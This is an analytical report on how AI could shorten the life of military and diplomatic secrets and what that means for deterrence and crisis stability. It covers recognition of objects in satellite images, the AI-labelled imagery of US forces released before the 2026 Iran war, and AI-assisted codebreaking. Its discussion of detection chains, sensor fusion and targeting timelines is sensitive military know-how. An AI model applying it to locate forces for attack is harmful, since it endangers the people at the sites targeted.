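# How AI could undermine secrecy in military and diplomatic planning, and what that does to deterrence and crisis stability

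## Why deterrence and diplomacy depend on secrecy

Military secrecy means keeping opponents from learning where a state's forces are, what they can do and how the state intends to use them. Diplomatic secrecy covers what a government wants from a negotiation and what it would settle for. Spies, scouts and codebreakers have long tried to uncover both, and artificial intelligence (AI) gives them new ways to do it. Software can label aircraft or vehicles in far more images than human analysts could look at, and it can help to read or steal communications. It can also infer hidden facts from open data, which anyone can obtain or buy, such as commercial satellite images, ship and flight signals, social media posts and public records.

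Nuclear-armed states keep part of their arsenals on submarines or trucks and count on an attacker failing to find them all. Governments in a dangerous confrontation often look for a way out through talks they keep secret from their own publics. If secrecy becomes harder to maintain, some of the arrangements that have kept crises from turning into wars may weaken. A few could get stronger, because secrets have also caused wars.

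### What states hide

Most of what a state conceals about war and diplomacy is a location, a capability, a plan, an intention or a negotiating position.

A missile on a truck or in a submarine is protected by its hidden location and is easy to destroy once an attacker knows where to aim. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, noted that every nuclear-armed state had missiles on road vehicles or in submarines, or both, even though such missiles are generally less accurate and carry smaller payloads than fixed ones. States presumably accepted these drawbacks because mobile missiles were more likely to survive an attack.

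An enemy can't counter a capability it doesn't know about. A new tank still works after the enemy has read about it, but some techniques stop working once the other side understands them. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes how the United States tracked Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s. A spy ring revealed the secret to the Soviet Union, which took countermeasures, and the United States needed years to regain part of the tracking ability it had lost.

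Keeping plans and their timing secret protects surprise, and often the chance of success. Japan went to war with Russia in 1904 using an offensive strategy that its intelligence service had made possible. Fearon (1995) points out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that Japan could hardly have used this strategy to frighten Russia into a compromise, because explaining how it planned to win would have made victory less likely.

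Governments hide their intentions to avoid losing support at home and abroad. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, concealed how firmly Germany backed Austria's plan to crush Serbia. He expected that if the truth came out, Germany would look like the aggressor and he would lose the support of the Social Democrats at home and of the public in Britain.

A government protects its share of a deal by keeping its negotiating position secret, especially the least it would accept. Fearon illustrates bargaining with two states that have $100 to divide and would each lose $20 by going to war. If each has an even chance of winning the full $100, war is worth $30 to either (half of $100, minus the $20 cost), so either would take $31 rather than fight. A rival who knows this can offer $31 and keep $69, while one who has to guess may offer $50 to be safe.

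### What deterrence needs hidden, and what it needs seen

Deterrence means dissuading an opponent from attacking. *What Deters and Why*, a 2018 study from the American research organisation RAND, sets out the classic distinction between deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment. Denial makes an attack look likely to fail, typically because the defender has enough forces on the spot to rule out a quick and easy victory. Punishment makes an attack look not worth the retaliation, which may fall somewhere else, even if the attack succeeds. The strategist Glenn Snyder argued in 1959 that attackers can assess denial more easily, because they can count troops but have to judge the defender's intentions to assess a threat of punishment.

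Deterrence depends on what the attacker believes, so a force that the attacker doesn't know about cannot deter them. The defender wants the attacker to know that the force exists, but not where it is or exactly how it would fight.

Nuclear deterrence relies mostly on the threat of punishment, and hiding the locations of weapons matters most here. A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Counterforce attacks target an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command systems, and a perfect one would leave no retaliation to fear. In a chapter for the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, a determined great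 power could have overrun such a country unless another great power protected it. North Korea's arsenal now makes it quite secure against invasion, provided that enough of the weapons would survive a first strike.

A few surviving missiles can be enough to deter an attack. Suppose a state has 20 missile trucks, and an attacker has a 90% chance of finding and destroying each one. On average, two trucks survive, and the chance that the attacker destroys all 20 is about 12% (0.9^20). If the chance per truck rises to 99%, the chance of destroying them all rises to about 82%, which still leaves the attacker with nearly a one-in-five risk of losing a city. The main weakness of this calculation is its assumption that finding one truck doesn't help the attacker find the others. If the whole force hides in the same way, one discovery could expose all of it.

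The theory of crisis stability, which the American economist Thomas Schelling worked out in 1960, deals with what happens when both sides fear such an attack. A crisis is stable when neither side gains by striking first. If one side's weapons could destroy the other's on the ground, each may come to think that waiting is more dangerous than attacking, and each knows that the other may be thinking the same. Acton defines a crisis as stable if neither side's expectation of being attacked gives it a reason to strike first. He stresses that Schelling never held that such fear was the only cause of nuclear war, or even the main one. The fear matters when relations have already gone badly wrong for some other reason.

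Fearon reduces the logic to an inequality. Let *f* be state A's chance of winning if it attacks first, and *s* its chance if state B does. Let *a* and *b* be the two sides' costs of war, as shares of what is at stake. A will leave B in peace only if A's share of the peacetime deal is worth more than *f* − *a*. B will leave A in peace only if A's share is less than *s* + *b*. A peace that needs no policeman is therefore possible only if

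*f* − *s* < *a* + *b*

If war costs each side 0.2, and the chance of winning is 0.6 for whoever strikes first and 0.4 for the other side, a peaceful division is possible because A will accept any share above 40% and B will let A have up to 60%. If both sides become able to find each other's forces, those chances might shift to 0.8 and 0.2. A then needs at least 60%, B will let it have no more than 40%, and no division satisfies both. Nuclear war is so costly that an acceptable division should nearly always exist. But when forces can be located, a successful counterforce attack both improves the attacker's odds and reduces its costs, which makes such a division harder to find.

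Leaked military plans can also provoke an adversary long before anyone considers using force. In early 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had examined a plan for a nuclear first strike during the Berlin crisis of the previous summer. Acton counts this discovery among the causes of Khrushchev's decision to send missiles to Cuba, which led to a more dangerous crisis than the one over Berlin.

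Governments do not always want stability. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin, 2026) shows that even Schelling argued both for stability and for deliberately raising risk. While he was writing about how to make mutual deterrence safe, he advised President Kennedy in a July 1961 memorandum that the point of using nuclear weapons in a conflict over Berlin would be to raise the risk facing the Soviet Union, whatever the bombs hit. Paul Nitze, then a senior Pentagon official, later objected that if one side used three weapons the other might use six, and that somebody would eventually decide on an all-out first strike. A state that bargains with risk in this way benefits from doubt about what it will do next, so it may not welcome a technology that removes that doubt.

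Escalation management means keeping a confrontation from growing in violence or scope. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) sorts crises by the incentives to use nuclear weapons first and by how well leaders can control escalation. Loss of secrecy could affect those incentives by making forces vulnerable. It could also affect leaders' control by closing back channels, the private lines of negotiation they use to look for ways to de-escalate.

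### How a secret can cause a war

So far secrecy has mostly seemed good for peace. Fearon's article is the best-known argument for the opposite view. Because war destroys things, there should always be some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. In the $100 example with even odds, any division that leaves each side more than $30 would work. Fearon tries to explain why states sometimes fail to find such a settlement.

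One of Fearon's answers is private information. If both sides feel certain of winning, each values war at $80 and will not accept less, so no split of the $100 satisfies both. One side's overconfidence can be enough to prevent a deal. In 1904 Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. In the same example, Russia would demand about $80 and Japan at least $30, which again adds up to more than $100. The Japanese knew far more than the Russians did about Japan's reformed army, and more about Russia's weaknesses in the region. Russia kept refusing to compromise over Korea and Manchuria because it did not believe Japan would dare to attack.

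Fearon's central argument is that a state cannot convince a rival it would fight just by saying so. If a threat were enough to make the rival moderate its demands, states that would give in would make it too, so the rival learns nothing from hearing it. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister truthfully told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but the German state secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

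A state's words are more credible when it makes sacrifices to back them up. Mobilising troops or signing an alliance can show resolve, meaning the willingness to suffer for what is at stake, because a bluffing state might not want to make those sacrifices. But the steps that convince others often make war more likely. To show that it is serious, a state may run a real risk of a war it does not want.

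A technology that exposed strength and resolve could therefore remove a cause of war. In Fearon's model, a state that knows everything about its rival demands the most the rival will concede without fighting, and the rival accepts. The exposed side avoids war but gets only slightly more of the $100 than the minimum it would accept. This outcome depends on the knowledge being correct. If the rival's true minimum is $40 and an overconfident inference puts it at $30, the offer of $31 leads to war. The model is also limited because it treats each state as a single rational actor. *What Deters and Why* cites Japan's decision for war in 1941 as a leading case of an aggressor ignoring strong evidence of the risks, and better information would not obviously have helped in that case.

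The conflict between secrecy and deterrence is acute for weapons that work only while they are secret. A government that hides such a weapon deters nobody with it. Green and Long take the title of one article from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that guarantees retaliation but doesn't tell anyone. Demonstrating a secret weapon invites a countermeasure, and announcing it without proof invites disbelief. Deception can sometimes help. In the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviet Union see that stealth aircraft worked while feeding it false information about how they worked, and in 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter them. *Conceal or Reveal*, a later article by Green and Long, concludes that states are more likely to reveal a capability when the adversary's ability to respond is in doubt and when they could duplicate what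 they might lose by revealing it.

All of this assumes that the owner of a secret chooses when to give it up. AI may take away the choice.

### Whether AI shortens the life of secrets

In *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) ask, "Will AI shorten the time over which secrets can be preserved?" The four work at OpenAI, one of the companies that build the most capable models, and they interviewed senior American national security officials and scholars. They see AI changing relations between states through military force and deterrence, the resources on which national power rests, and governments' ability to understand their situation, which is where the question about secrets belongs. They don't predict an answer, and they don't assume that more knowledge is safer, because a government may strike out of fear when it sees too little but may also become confident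 that it can win when it sees a great deal.

They divide secrets into two classes. Social secrets are hidden facts about people, such as a war plan or a negotiating position. These last as long as security measures hold and human behaviour stays hard to predict. In the extreme case, AI might infer roughly what was said in a closed-door discussion that nobody had leaked. Technological secrets are hidden knowledge about the physical or mathematical world. The British signals intelligence agency GCHQ discovered public-key cryptography, a way for strangers to exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, and kept it secret for years until others described it in the open literature. Anyone clever enough could find the same mathematics without stealing it from GCHQ, and so could a sufficiently capable machine.

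The distinction is useful because guards and safes protect a social secret but don't prevent independent discovery. There are also limits to what intelligence can learn about social secrets. In a chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Fearon gives the example of a general who picks the line of attack by tossing coins in a private room. No amount of intelligence can predict the result, at least until the order goes out, because the information does not exist anywhere an outsider could look.

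Locations fit neither class well. A missile truck's location is a physical fact, but no one can derive it from the laws of physics. Someone has to observe it or infer it from the drivers' habits. Pruet and colleagues concentrate on general-purpose models and set aside narrower uses such as image recognition, so their framework is less useful for locations, the kind of secret that matters most for the survival of nuclear forces. They touch on locations in a scenario where AI speeds up the science of detecting submarines.

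They also note that a state could lose its own secrets to AI while finding its rivals harder to read, because a breakthrough made inside a datacentre gives outsiders almost nothing to observe. *From Crisis Management to Chaos Management* (Laird, 2026), a commentary on the OpenAI paper, concludes that openness between rivals would become more valuable as concealment became harder. That is plausible for forces that each side wants the other to recognise as defensive, but much less plausible for the minimum terms a negotiator would accept.

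### How long a secret has to last

A secret doesn't have to last forever to be useful, and few do. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken includes how long to conceal something among the choices that matter in competition between great powers. The right measure is secrecy lifetime, or how long a fact stays hidden compared with how long it must stay hidden to be useful. Pruet and colleagues note that the United States protects some information only briefly, some for 50 or 75 years, and the design details of weapons of mass destruction indefinitely. A truck that moves every six hours needs each position to stay secret for six hours. If an opponent takes ten hours to get from an image to an attack, the truck is safe even though the opponent has photographed it. If faster software cuts the ten hours to four, the truck is in danger, even though its crew hides it as well as before.

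The harm from a speedup in uncovering secrets depends not only on its size but also on how long a secret must last compared with how long an opponent needs to uncover it. A plan for tomorrow morning can survive an opponent who needs a week to work it out. A weapon design that must stay secret indefinitely is exposed to every future improvement in the tools for finding it. So is an encrypted message about a lasting commitment, because an opponent can store it now and read it later.

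An analyst can judge how much a possible exposure matters by asking five questions, which the American tracking of Soviet submarines illustrates. The first is what is hidden. The United States was hiding its ability to follow submarines that the Soviet Union thought safe. The second is how long it must stay hidden. The Americans needed secrecy for as long as they wanted to rely on this ability, since the Soviet Union could develop countermeasures once it knew. The third is who could discover the secret, and how. The Soviet Union learned of it through a spy ring, though Soviet engineers might have found the weakness themselves. The fourth is what the hider can do to protect itself. It can limit who knows, mislead the opponent about the method, or prepare a replacement. The fifth is what happens if the secret is lost. The United States lost a wartime advantage for years. Soviet submarines became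 harder to follow, which probably made the Soviet second-strike capability more secure and gave Moscow less reason to fear a first strike.

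## Finding troops, aircraft and ships from space

Before a satellite image of an airfield can endanger the aircraft parked there, somebody has to notice the aircraft, identify them, check that they have not left and pass the information to a force that can attack in time. AI speeds up some of these steps much more than others. The war that the United States and Israel began with Iran in February 2026 is an unusually good case for studying this difference, because a small Chinese company began publicly posting AI-labelled pictures of American forces eight days before the first strikes.

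### From an image to an attack

The steps form a chain: collection, detection, identification, tracking and use.

Collection means getting the image or signal, and AI does little to speed it up. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about 90 minutes, but the Earth turns underneath it, so a single satellite may not get a good view of the same airfield again for days. Software can help choose where the camera points, but only more satellites can shorten the wait between views.

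Detection means noticing that an image contains something of interest, and it is the step where AI saves the most time. Automatic recognition software finds and labels objects such as aircraft or vehicles in images or signals. Engineers typically train a neural network on many examples, then cut each new image into small squares called tiles. The network scores each tile for how likely it is to contain, say, an aircraft, and any score above the operator's chosen threshold raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more real aircraft but also raises more false alarms.

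Labelling examples by hand used to be a large part of the cost of building a recognition model. *CGEarthEye* (2025) describes a model that avoided much of that work. Its developers built it for images from Jilin-1, a Chinese commercial satellite network, and first trained it on more than 15 million unlabelled images, including views of the same places at different times. From these, the model learned what the ground generally looks like from above. The developers could then adapt it to a range of tasks without changing the main network, and in that form it beat earlier models on ten test datasets. A company with a model like this can train it to recognise a new type of object fairly cheaply.

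Identification means deciding what the object is, such as whether an aircraft is a tanker or a bomber. Types with a distinctive outline are easy to identify. The E-3 Sentry, an American aircraft that watches the sky with radar and directs other aircraft, carries a large disc above its fuselage that a good satellite camera can pick out. It is much harder to tell whether a vehicle under a tarpaulin is a missile truck or an ordinary lorry.

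Software that combines data from several sources helps militaries track an object from one sighting to the next and use that information to choose and hit targets. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the American military's Maven Smart System combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, and electronic communications to show where enemy forces were. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. The count does not separate out the targets that AI helped to find. After news media reported the destruction of civilian facilities, critics blamed overreliance on AI for some of the errors.

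Faster image searching could by itself account for the cut from ten hours to four that endangered the missile truck in the previous section. Suppose it takes one hour to deliver the image, six and a half hours for analysts to search it, and two and a half hours to decide, plan and strike. Software that searches the image in half an hour would reduce the total to four hours. Further improvements to the software could save at most another half-hour, because the remaining time is spent sending the image, making decisions, and planning and carrying out the strike.

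### What different satellites can see

Optical satellites take photographs, so they need daylight and a clear sky. Their resolution is roughly the width of ground that one pixel covers. The European Union's free Sentinel-2 images have 10-metre pixels and cover most places about every five days. The American company Planet photographs nearly all the world's land every day at about 3 metres. The sharpest commercial cameras, from companies such as Vantor in the United States and Airbus in Europe, reach about 30 centimetres, and Vantor advertises that it can photograph some places up to 15 times a day. An F-22 fighter is 19 metres long, so it spans more than 60 pixels in the sharpest images and about six in Planet's daily ones, but only about two in Sentinel-2 images, which is too few for any software to identify the type of aircraft reliably.

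Coarse images are still useful for checking a claim about a known place. For a Washington Post analysis that appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported* (2026), reporters checked 128 satellite pictures of damaged American bases, released by Iranian media, against Sentinel-2 images and, where available, sharper ones from Planet. They confirmed 109 and left the other 19 out of their damage count because the comparison was inconclusive.

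Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. A single small antenna would give a blurred picture, so the satellite combines echoes from many points along its path to produce an image as sharp as one from a much larger antenna. The best commercial versions of this technique, called synthetic aperture radar, have a resolution of about 25 centimetres. Metal objects show up strongly, but the images look like patterns of bright spots and are harder for both people and software to interpret than photographs.

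Other satellites can locate radio transmitters. Several of them pick up the same signal and compare small differences in its arrival time and frequency. Each comparison places the transmitter somewhere along a curve on the ground, and the curves cross near its position. This estimate is usually much less precise than a position taken from a photograph, so analysts often use it to decide where to point a camera. The method makes air defence radars easy to find, because they have to transmit to do their job, but it can't locate a unit that keeps radio silence.

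Ships and aircraft also broadcast their identity and position to prevent collisions, ships through the Automatic Identification System (AIS) and aircraft through ADS-B. Anyone with a receiver can pick up these signals. Crews can switch the systems off or send false positions, and warships often don't transmit. But another craft's signal may still reveal a ship's location, as when a patrol aircraft flies out to meet it with its transmitter on.

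When a target moves, the time between satellite images matters as much as their sharpness. A ship sailing at 20 knots covers about 220 kilometres in six hours. If its direction is unknown, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 155,000 square kilometres, somewhat larger than Greece. After two hours, a third of the time, the circle is only a ninth as large, about 17,000 square kilometres. More satellites shrink the circle by shortening the time between images, and AI makes it possible to search the whole circle before the next pass.

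### Why most alarms can be false

A detector's usefulness depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the target is among everything searched. Suppose an area of 100 by 100 kilometres is divided into 1,000,000 tiles, each 100 metres on a side, and 50 of the tiles contain a military vehicle. A detector that recognises 95% of real vehicles and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of empty tiles would find about 48 of the 50 vehicles. It would also raise about 1,000 false alarms, because there are so many empty tiles, so fewer than 5% of its alarms would be real.

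An army that fired at every alarm would waste more than 95% of its missiles. But the same detector is a great help to an analyst, who at ten seconds a tile could check the 1,048 alarms in about three hours instead of spending almost 2,800 hours searching the whole area.

A second sensor can remove almost all the false alarms. Suppose a radar satellite that is as accurate as the camera, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the camera's, checks the 1,048 tiles. It confirms about 45 of the 48 vehicles and repeats about one of the 1,000 false alarms, so about 98% of the remaining alarms are real. Each positive result multiplies the odds that a tile contains a vehicle by 950 (95% divided by 0.1%). The odds start at about 1 to 20,000, rise to 1 to 21 after the camera and reach 45 to 1 after the radar.

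This improvement depends on the two sensors making independent mistakes. A farm vehicle of the right size and shape may fool both the camera and the radar, and decoys are built to do so. If 100 of the 1,000 false alarms also pass the radar check, only about 31% of the remaining alarms are real. The radar also has to image the site before the vehicles leave.

Knowing where to look works as well as adding a second sensor. An airbase might cover 1,000 of those tiles and have aircraft on 50 of them. The same detector would find about 48 of the aircraft and raise about one false alarm, so 98% of its alarms would be real after a single look. Success at airbases is therefore weak evidence that the same software could find vehicles scattered across open country. High scores on test collections can also mislead, because these collections usually contain far more targets per image than the images in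 a real search.

### Labelled pictures of American forces

MizarVision, a Chinese company with fewer than 200 employees, released its first large batch of pictures on 20 February 2026, and the United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February. NDTV's *China's Eyes In Space Exposed US War Machine Before 1st Bomb Fell* reports that the company used AI tools to add Chinese labels, which gave the aircraft types and marked missile defence systems. One set showed 11 F-22s at Ovda Air Base in Israel, seven parked and four on the runway. The F-22's stealth design reduces its radar echo but does not hide it from a camera overhead. Other pictures showed seven E-3s at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia, and a tanker, two transport aircraft and about seven attack helicopters at al-Udeid in Qatar. By 1 March the company had also released pictures of bases in Jordan, Kuwait, Bahrain and the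 United Arab Emirates.

MizarVision also posted an image of the aircraft carrier USS Gerald R. Ford after it left Crete, with the aircraft types on its deck identified. Another image appeared to show the carrier USS Abraham Lincoln meeting a supply ship near Oman. Flight-tracking data added another clue when analysts followed an American patrol aircraft from Bahrain towards the part of the Arabian Sea where they believed the Lincoln was sailing.

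A second Chinese company, Jing'an Technology, made bolder claims. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces*, Jing'an said it had cross-checked ship and flight data for a few days around the start of February and located more than 100 American warships and dozens of military aircraft, with over 100,000 recorded movements. It also released, and later deleted, what it called a recording of two B-2 stealth bombers talking during the first attacks. American officials and former intelligence analysts doubted that Chinese firms could break into the communications of stealth aircraft. Even a genuine recording would show only that the crews had used a channel somebody could receive, not that AI had found the bombers.

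MizarVision does not disclose where its data come from. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, understood that the company bought many images from the operators of Jilin-1, which has more than 100 satellites, many with a resolution finer than a metre. Some of MizarVision's pictures appeared to come from Vantor and Airbus. Vantor said it sold no imagery to Chinese entities, Planet said it had checked that the wartime pictures were not from its satellites, and Airbus did not respond. A person in China's private defence industry who knew the platform said that MizarVision had no real-time access to American imaging sources, and that it was unusual in concentrating on the American military.

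The companies had reasons to exaggerate. MizarVision claims on its website that it can follow American medium-range missiles being moved in Asia in real time, and that it saw the build-up against Venezuela months ahead. Yet the American raid that captured Venezuela's president surprised Beijing. Dennis Wilder, a former senior CIA official, suggested that Chinese intelligence felt under pressure and that boasts from private companies were one way of dealing with it. The airfield pictures are much less open to doubt than the website's claims, because anyone can count the aircraft in them.

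### Whether the pictures helped Iran aim

Within days of the war's start, FlightGlobal noted that Iran had attacked several of the facilities and assets in MizarVision's posts. They included al-Udeid and Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan, where Iran destroyed a $300 million missile defence radar. This overlap is limited evidence that Iran used the pictures, because MizarVision posted so many bases and Iran attacked so many that some would be in both groups even if no Iranian officer had seen the posts. MizarVision had covered bases in seven countries. The Associated Press found in *Iran targeted US air defenses then hit aircraft and buildings* (2026) that Iran and its allied militias had damaged 26 bases and other sites with American equipment by the end of August.

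An anonymous source in the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) told ABC News that the Pentagon believed Iran's Revolutionary Guards were using the AI-labelled images to help choose targets. Army Recognition's *Iran Uses Chinese AI Satellite Imagery to Target U.S. Military Bases* (2026), a trade-press account of that report from early April, adds that the labels let operators identify bases and equipment in minutes rather than hours. That speed is plausible, but the claim that Iran used the labels rests on one unnamed person. Other American officials disagreed at the time about whether such products posed a real threat or whether adversaries were using them at all.

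The US government's wording in May was more careful. In its *Fact Sheet* on sanctions imposed on 8 May, the State Department said that MizarVision, the company known for AI labels, had "published" open-source images of American activity, but it accused a different Chinese company, The Earth Eye, of having "provided" satellite imagery to Iran. Chang Guang, which operates Jilin-1, had collected images of American and allied bases to support Iranian requests, according to VOA, the US government's broadcaster.

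Reports over the following months also focused on images. On 17 July Iranian missiles hit a housing area at Muwaffaq Salti where American soldiers were sleeping, killing three of them. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Chinese sources gave satelite imagery to Iran for strikes on US bases*, American officials told the Wall Street Journal that Iran had obtained high-resolution pictures of the base from Chinese sources both before and after the attack. The officials named no companies and did not accuse the Chinese government of direct involvement. Beijing denied that Chinese companies supplied such material. A White House official said that no outside help had improved Iran's ability to hit American targets.

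CNN's sources, in a report on 25 September, said that Chinese data had enabled the July strike and were helping Iran to follow ships in the Strait of Hormuz, according to Militarnyi's *Iran Uses Chinese Satellite Data to Attack U.S. Bases* (2026). Gültekin Karahacıoğlu (2026), writing for the Turkish news agency Anadolu, reports their explanation that better knowledge of a ship's position let Iran time the launch of simple heat-seeking drones that could not be steered in flight. The sources also credited Russian help and Iran's growing experience. They said it was hard to establish how much China had helped, and they did not know whether Beijing had ordered the help or merely tolerated it.

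Russia probably helped too. Ynetnews' *Russian satellites helped Iran target US and regional sites* (2026), a Reuters story from April, cites a Ukrainian intelligence assessment that Russian satellites had made at least 24 surveys across 11 countries and that Moscow had shared the imagery with Tehran. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in saying so, but American officials later said something similar. In September CNN reconstructed the orbits of Russian satellites and found that 14 had passed over Prince Sultan Air Base two days before Iran's attack on 27 March, which wounded 12 Americans and destroyed an E-3. According to Militarnyi's *Russian Satellites May Have Helped Iran Strike U.S. Base* (2026), one of the 14 took detailed pictures, up to eight could intercept radar signals, two could detect heat and three carried imaging radar.

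The base-rate arithmetic supports using such a mix, because heat sensors, radar and photographs produce different kinds of errors. The overflights alone are weak evidence that Russia passed data to Iran, because reconnaissance satellites regularly pass over most of the world. The Ukrainian news agency УНН (2026) reported that CNN had not independently confirmed that the data reached Iran. Two American officials and other sources told CNN they had evidence that some of it did. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reportedly used Russian satellites to target US bases in Middle East* repeats the report's argument that strikes this precise would have been impossible without the satellites. That claim is too strong for a base whose runways and taxiways appear on public maps, and American officials disagreed about how much the Russian help mattered.

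On 3 December CNBC reported, citing documents it had seen, that Chang Guang's researchers had used Nvidia processors to develop a system for analysing satellite images. The Arab Times' *Nvidia Chips Used to Train AI for Chinese Satellite Network* (2026) identifies the system as CGEarthEye and the processors as Nvidia's A800 chips. *American chips, Iranian strikes* (Stephen N R, 2026) describes an April report in the Financial Times, which cited Iranian military documents. According to that report, Iran's Revolutionary Guards agreed in September 2024 to pay about $36.6 million for control of a Chinese-built satellite from the Jilin-1 network. The newspaper linked the satellite to surveillance of American bases in Saudi Arabia and Jordan. China's foreign ministry denied the story.

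If the purchase took place, it matters a good deal, because a state that controls a satellite can choose where it looks and doesn't depend on a supplier to sell it images. The link to AI is much weaker. The evidence for it is that one company built both the Nvidia-trained recognition model and the network to which the satellite belonged. CNBC could not establish whether anyone had used the model on the images connected with Iranian strikes.

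### What AI added

AI's clearest contribution came before the war, when MizarVision, a company with fewer than 200 employees, covered airfields in seven countries and two carrier groups within about ten days and released the labelled pictures for free. Trained analysts could have labelled any one of these pictures by hand, as intelligence agencies have done for decades, but doing them all without automatic recognition would have been a lot of work for a company of that size. How much its staff corrected the labels is unknown. The pictures showed foreign governments, journalists and anyone else who looked roughly which aircraft the United States was assembling and where.

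The evidence that AI made Iran's strikes more effective is much weaker, mainly because most of the targets were fixed structures, such as hangars, barracks and fuel depots, whose positions Iran had years to record. The Washington Post analysis counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment that Iran had damaged or destroyed at 15 American sites by mid-April. Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, said that American plans had underestimated "the depth of Iran's pre-positioned targeting intelligence on fixed U.S. infrastructure".

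Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel who reviewed the Post's images, called Iran's attacks precise and saw no random craters. The Wall Street Journal reported that early strikes often missed militarily significant targets and that targeting improved over the summer. These accounts are compatible, because a missile can land exactly where its crew aimed and still hit an empty warehouse. Known coordinates and accurate weapons explain the precision. Fresh images could explain the better choice of targets, because they show which buildings are in use and which survived an earlier strike. An analyst with a sharp image of a single base can see this without AI.

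The E-3 at Prince Sultan could move, but satellite images suggest that its crews had repeatedly parked it in the same place on an unprotected taxiway. If Iran did use data from the Russian satellites that passed over two days before the attack, it had two days to find the aircraft and strike, so using AI to cut the analysis from hours to minutes would hardly have mattered.

Faster recognition should help most with ships in the Strait of Hormuz, because their positions go out of date quickly. The accounts of CNN's report credit the improvement there to Chinese satellite data and do not mention AI. AI may well have played a part, since a person or a program has to pick out the ships in each new image, but so far this is a guess.

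Maximilian Bremer, a retired US Air Force officer, told the Post that the battlefield had become "translucent and increasingly transparent". That is fair for large bases in known places, though satellites had made it largely true before anyone added AI. When a reporter asked about adversaries passing intelligence to Iran, the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, replied that "ultimately we move things around". If an aircraft moves every night, a two-day-old picture of it is useless to an attacker. The attacker has to find the aircraft again within hours, so the speed of the software starts to matter.

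## Reading protected communications

If an aircraft moves every night, someone has to tell its crew where to go, and an opponent who can read that order doesn't need to search for the aircraft. Military orders, embassy cables and instructions to negotiators are mostly sent encrypted. The sender scrambles them with a secret number called a key, and only someone with the right key can unscramble them.

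An opponent can get past this protection in four ways. It can break the encryption, steal the text from a computer at either end, learn from who talks to whom and when, or search the calls and messages that it collects but has never had the staff to translate and read. AI helps with all four, and only breaking the encryption requires new mathematics.

### Breaking the encryption

Codebreakers look for mathematical shortcuts because trying every key would take too long. A 128-bit key, a common length, has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and a machine that tested a billion billion of them every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. Cryptographers may call a cipher broken as soon as somebody finds a shortcut, even one too slow to use. For example, a method a million times faster than trying every key would still take the same machine about ten million years.

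Strangers who want to exchange secret messages first have to agree on a key, and most do so with one of two public-key methods, RSA or elliptic curves. Both rely on calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. With RSA, anyone can multiply two large prime numbers, but nobody has published a practical way to recover them from the product when they are large enough, or proved that no such way exists. Cryptographers trust these methods because capable people have tried to break them for decades and failed, so the strength of that evidence depends on how capable those people were.

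AI has made the attackers better. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with one of its models. One significantly weakened HAWK, a new method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. The other worked on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher for scrambling messages. AES repeats its scrambling step at least ten times, and researchers usually test attacks on versions with fewer repeats. Neither attack affected any system in use, but both were substantial advances in codebreaking research.

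### What the companies disclosed in December 2026

On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes for the United States and protects American ones, told the operators of the country's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. The NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* describes this as a family of methods designed to resist quantum computers, which could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography if anyone built one large enough. This time the NSA also gave AI as a reason for haste. Its announcement, quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". In a joint statement with two other American agencies, the NSA added that recent AI advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread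 threat" to that cryptography.

Britain confirmed the discovery the next day. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms in use. According to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which he thought would remain "the domain of national security".

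On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so updating a faulty program will not remove them. The companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and saw no immediate threat to the public.

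They withheld the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also did not say how much easier an attack had become, or whether both companies had found the same weaknesses.

The findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards institute, which rely on different mathematics. Some confusion arose because Anthropic had published separate research on 30 November about lattices, the mathematics behind those new standards. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the NSA's warning to the lattice papers, but the companies later said the two were unrelated. The lattice research described a theoretical attack with no practical consequences, though Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in the new standards over the long run.

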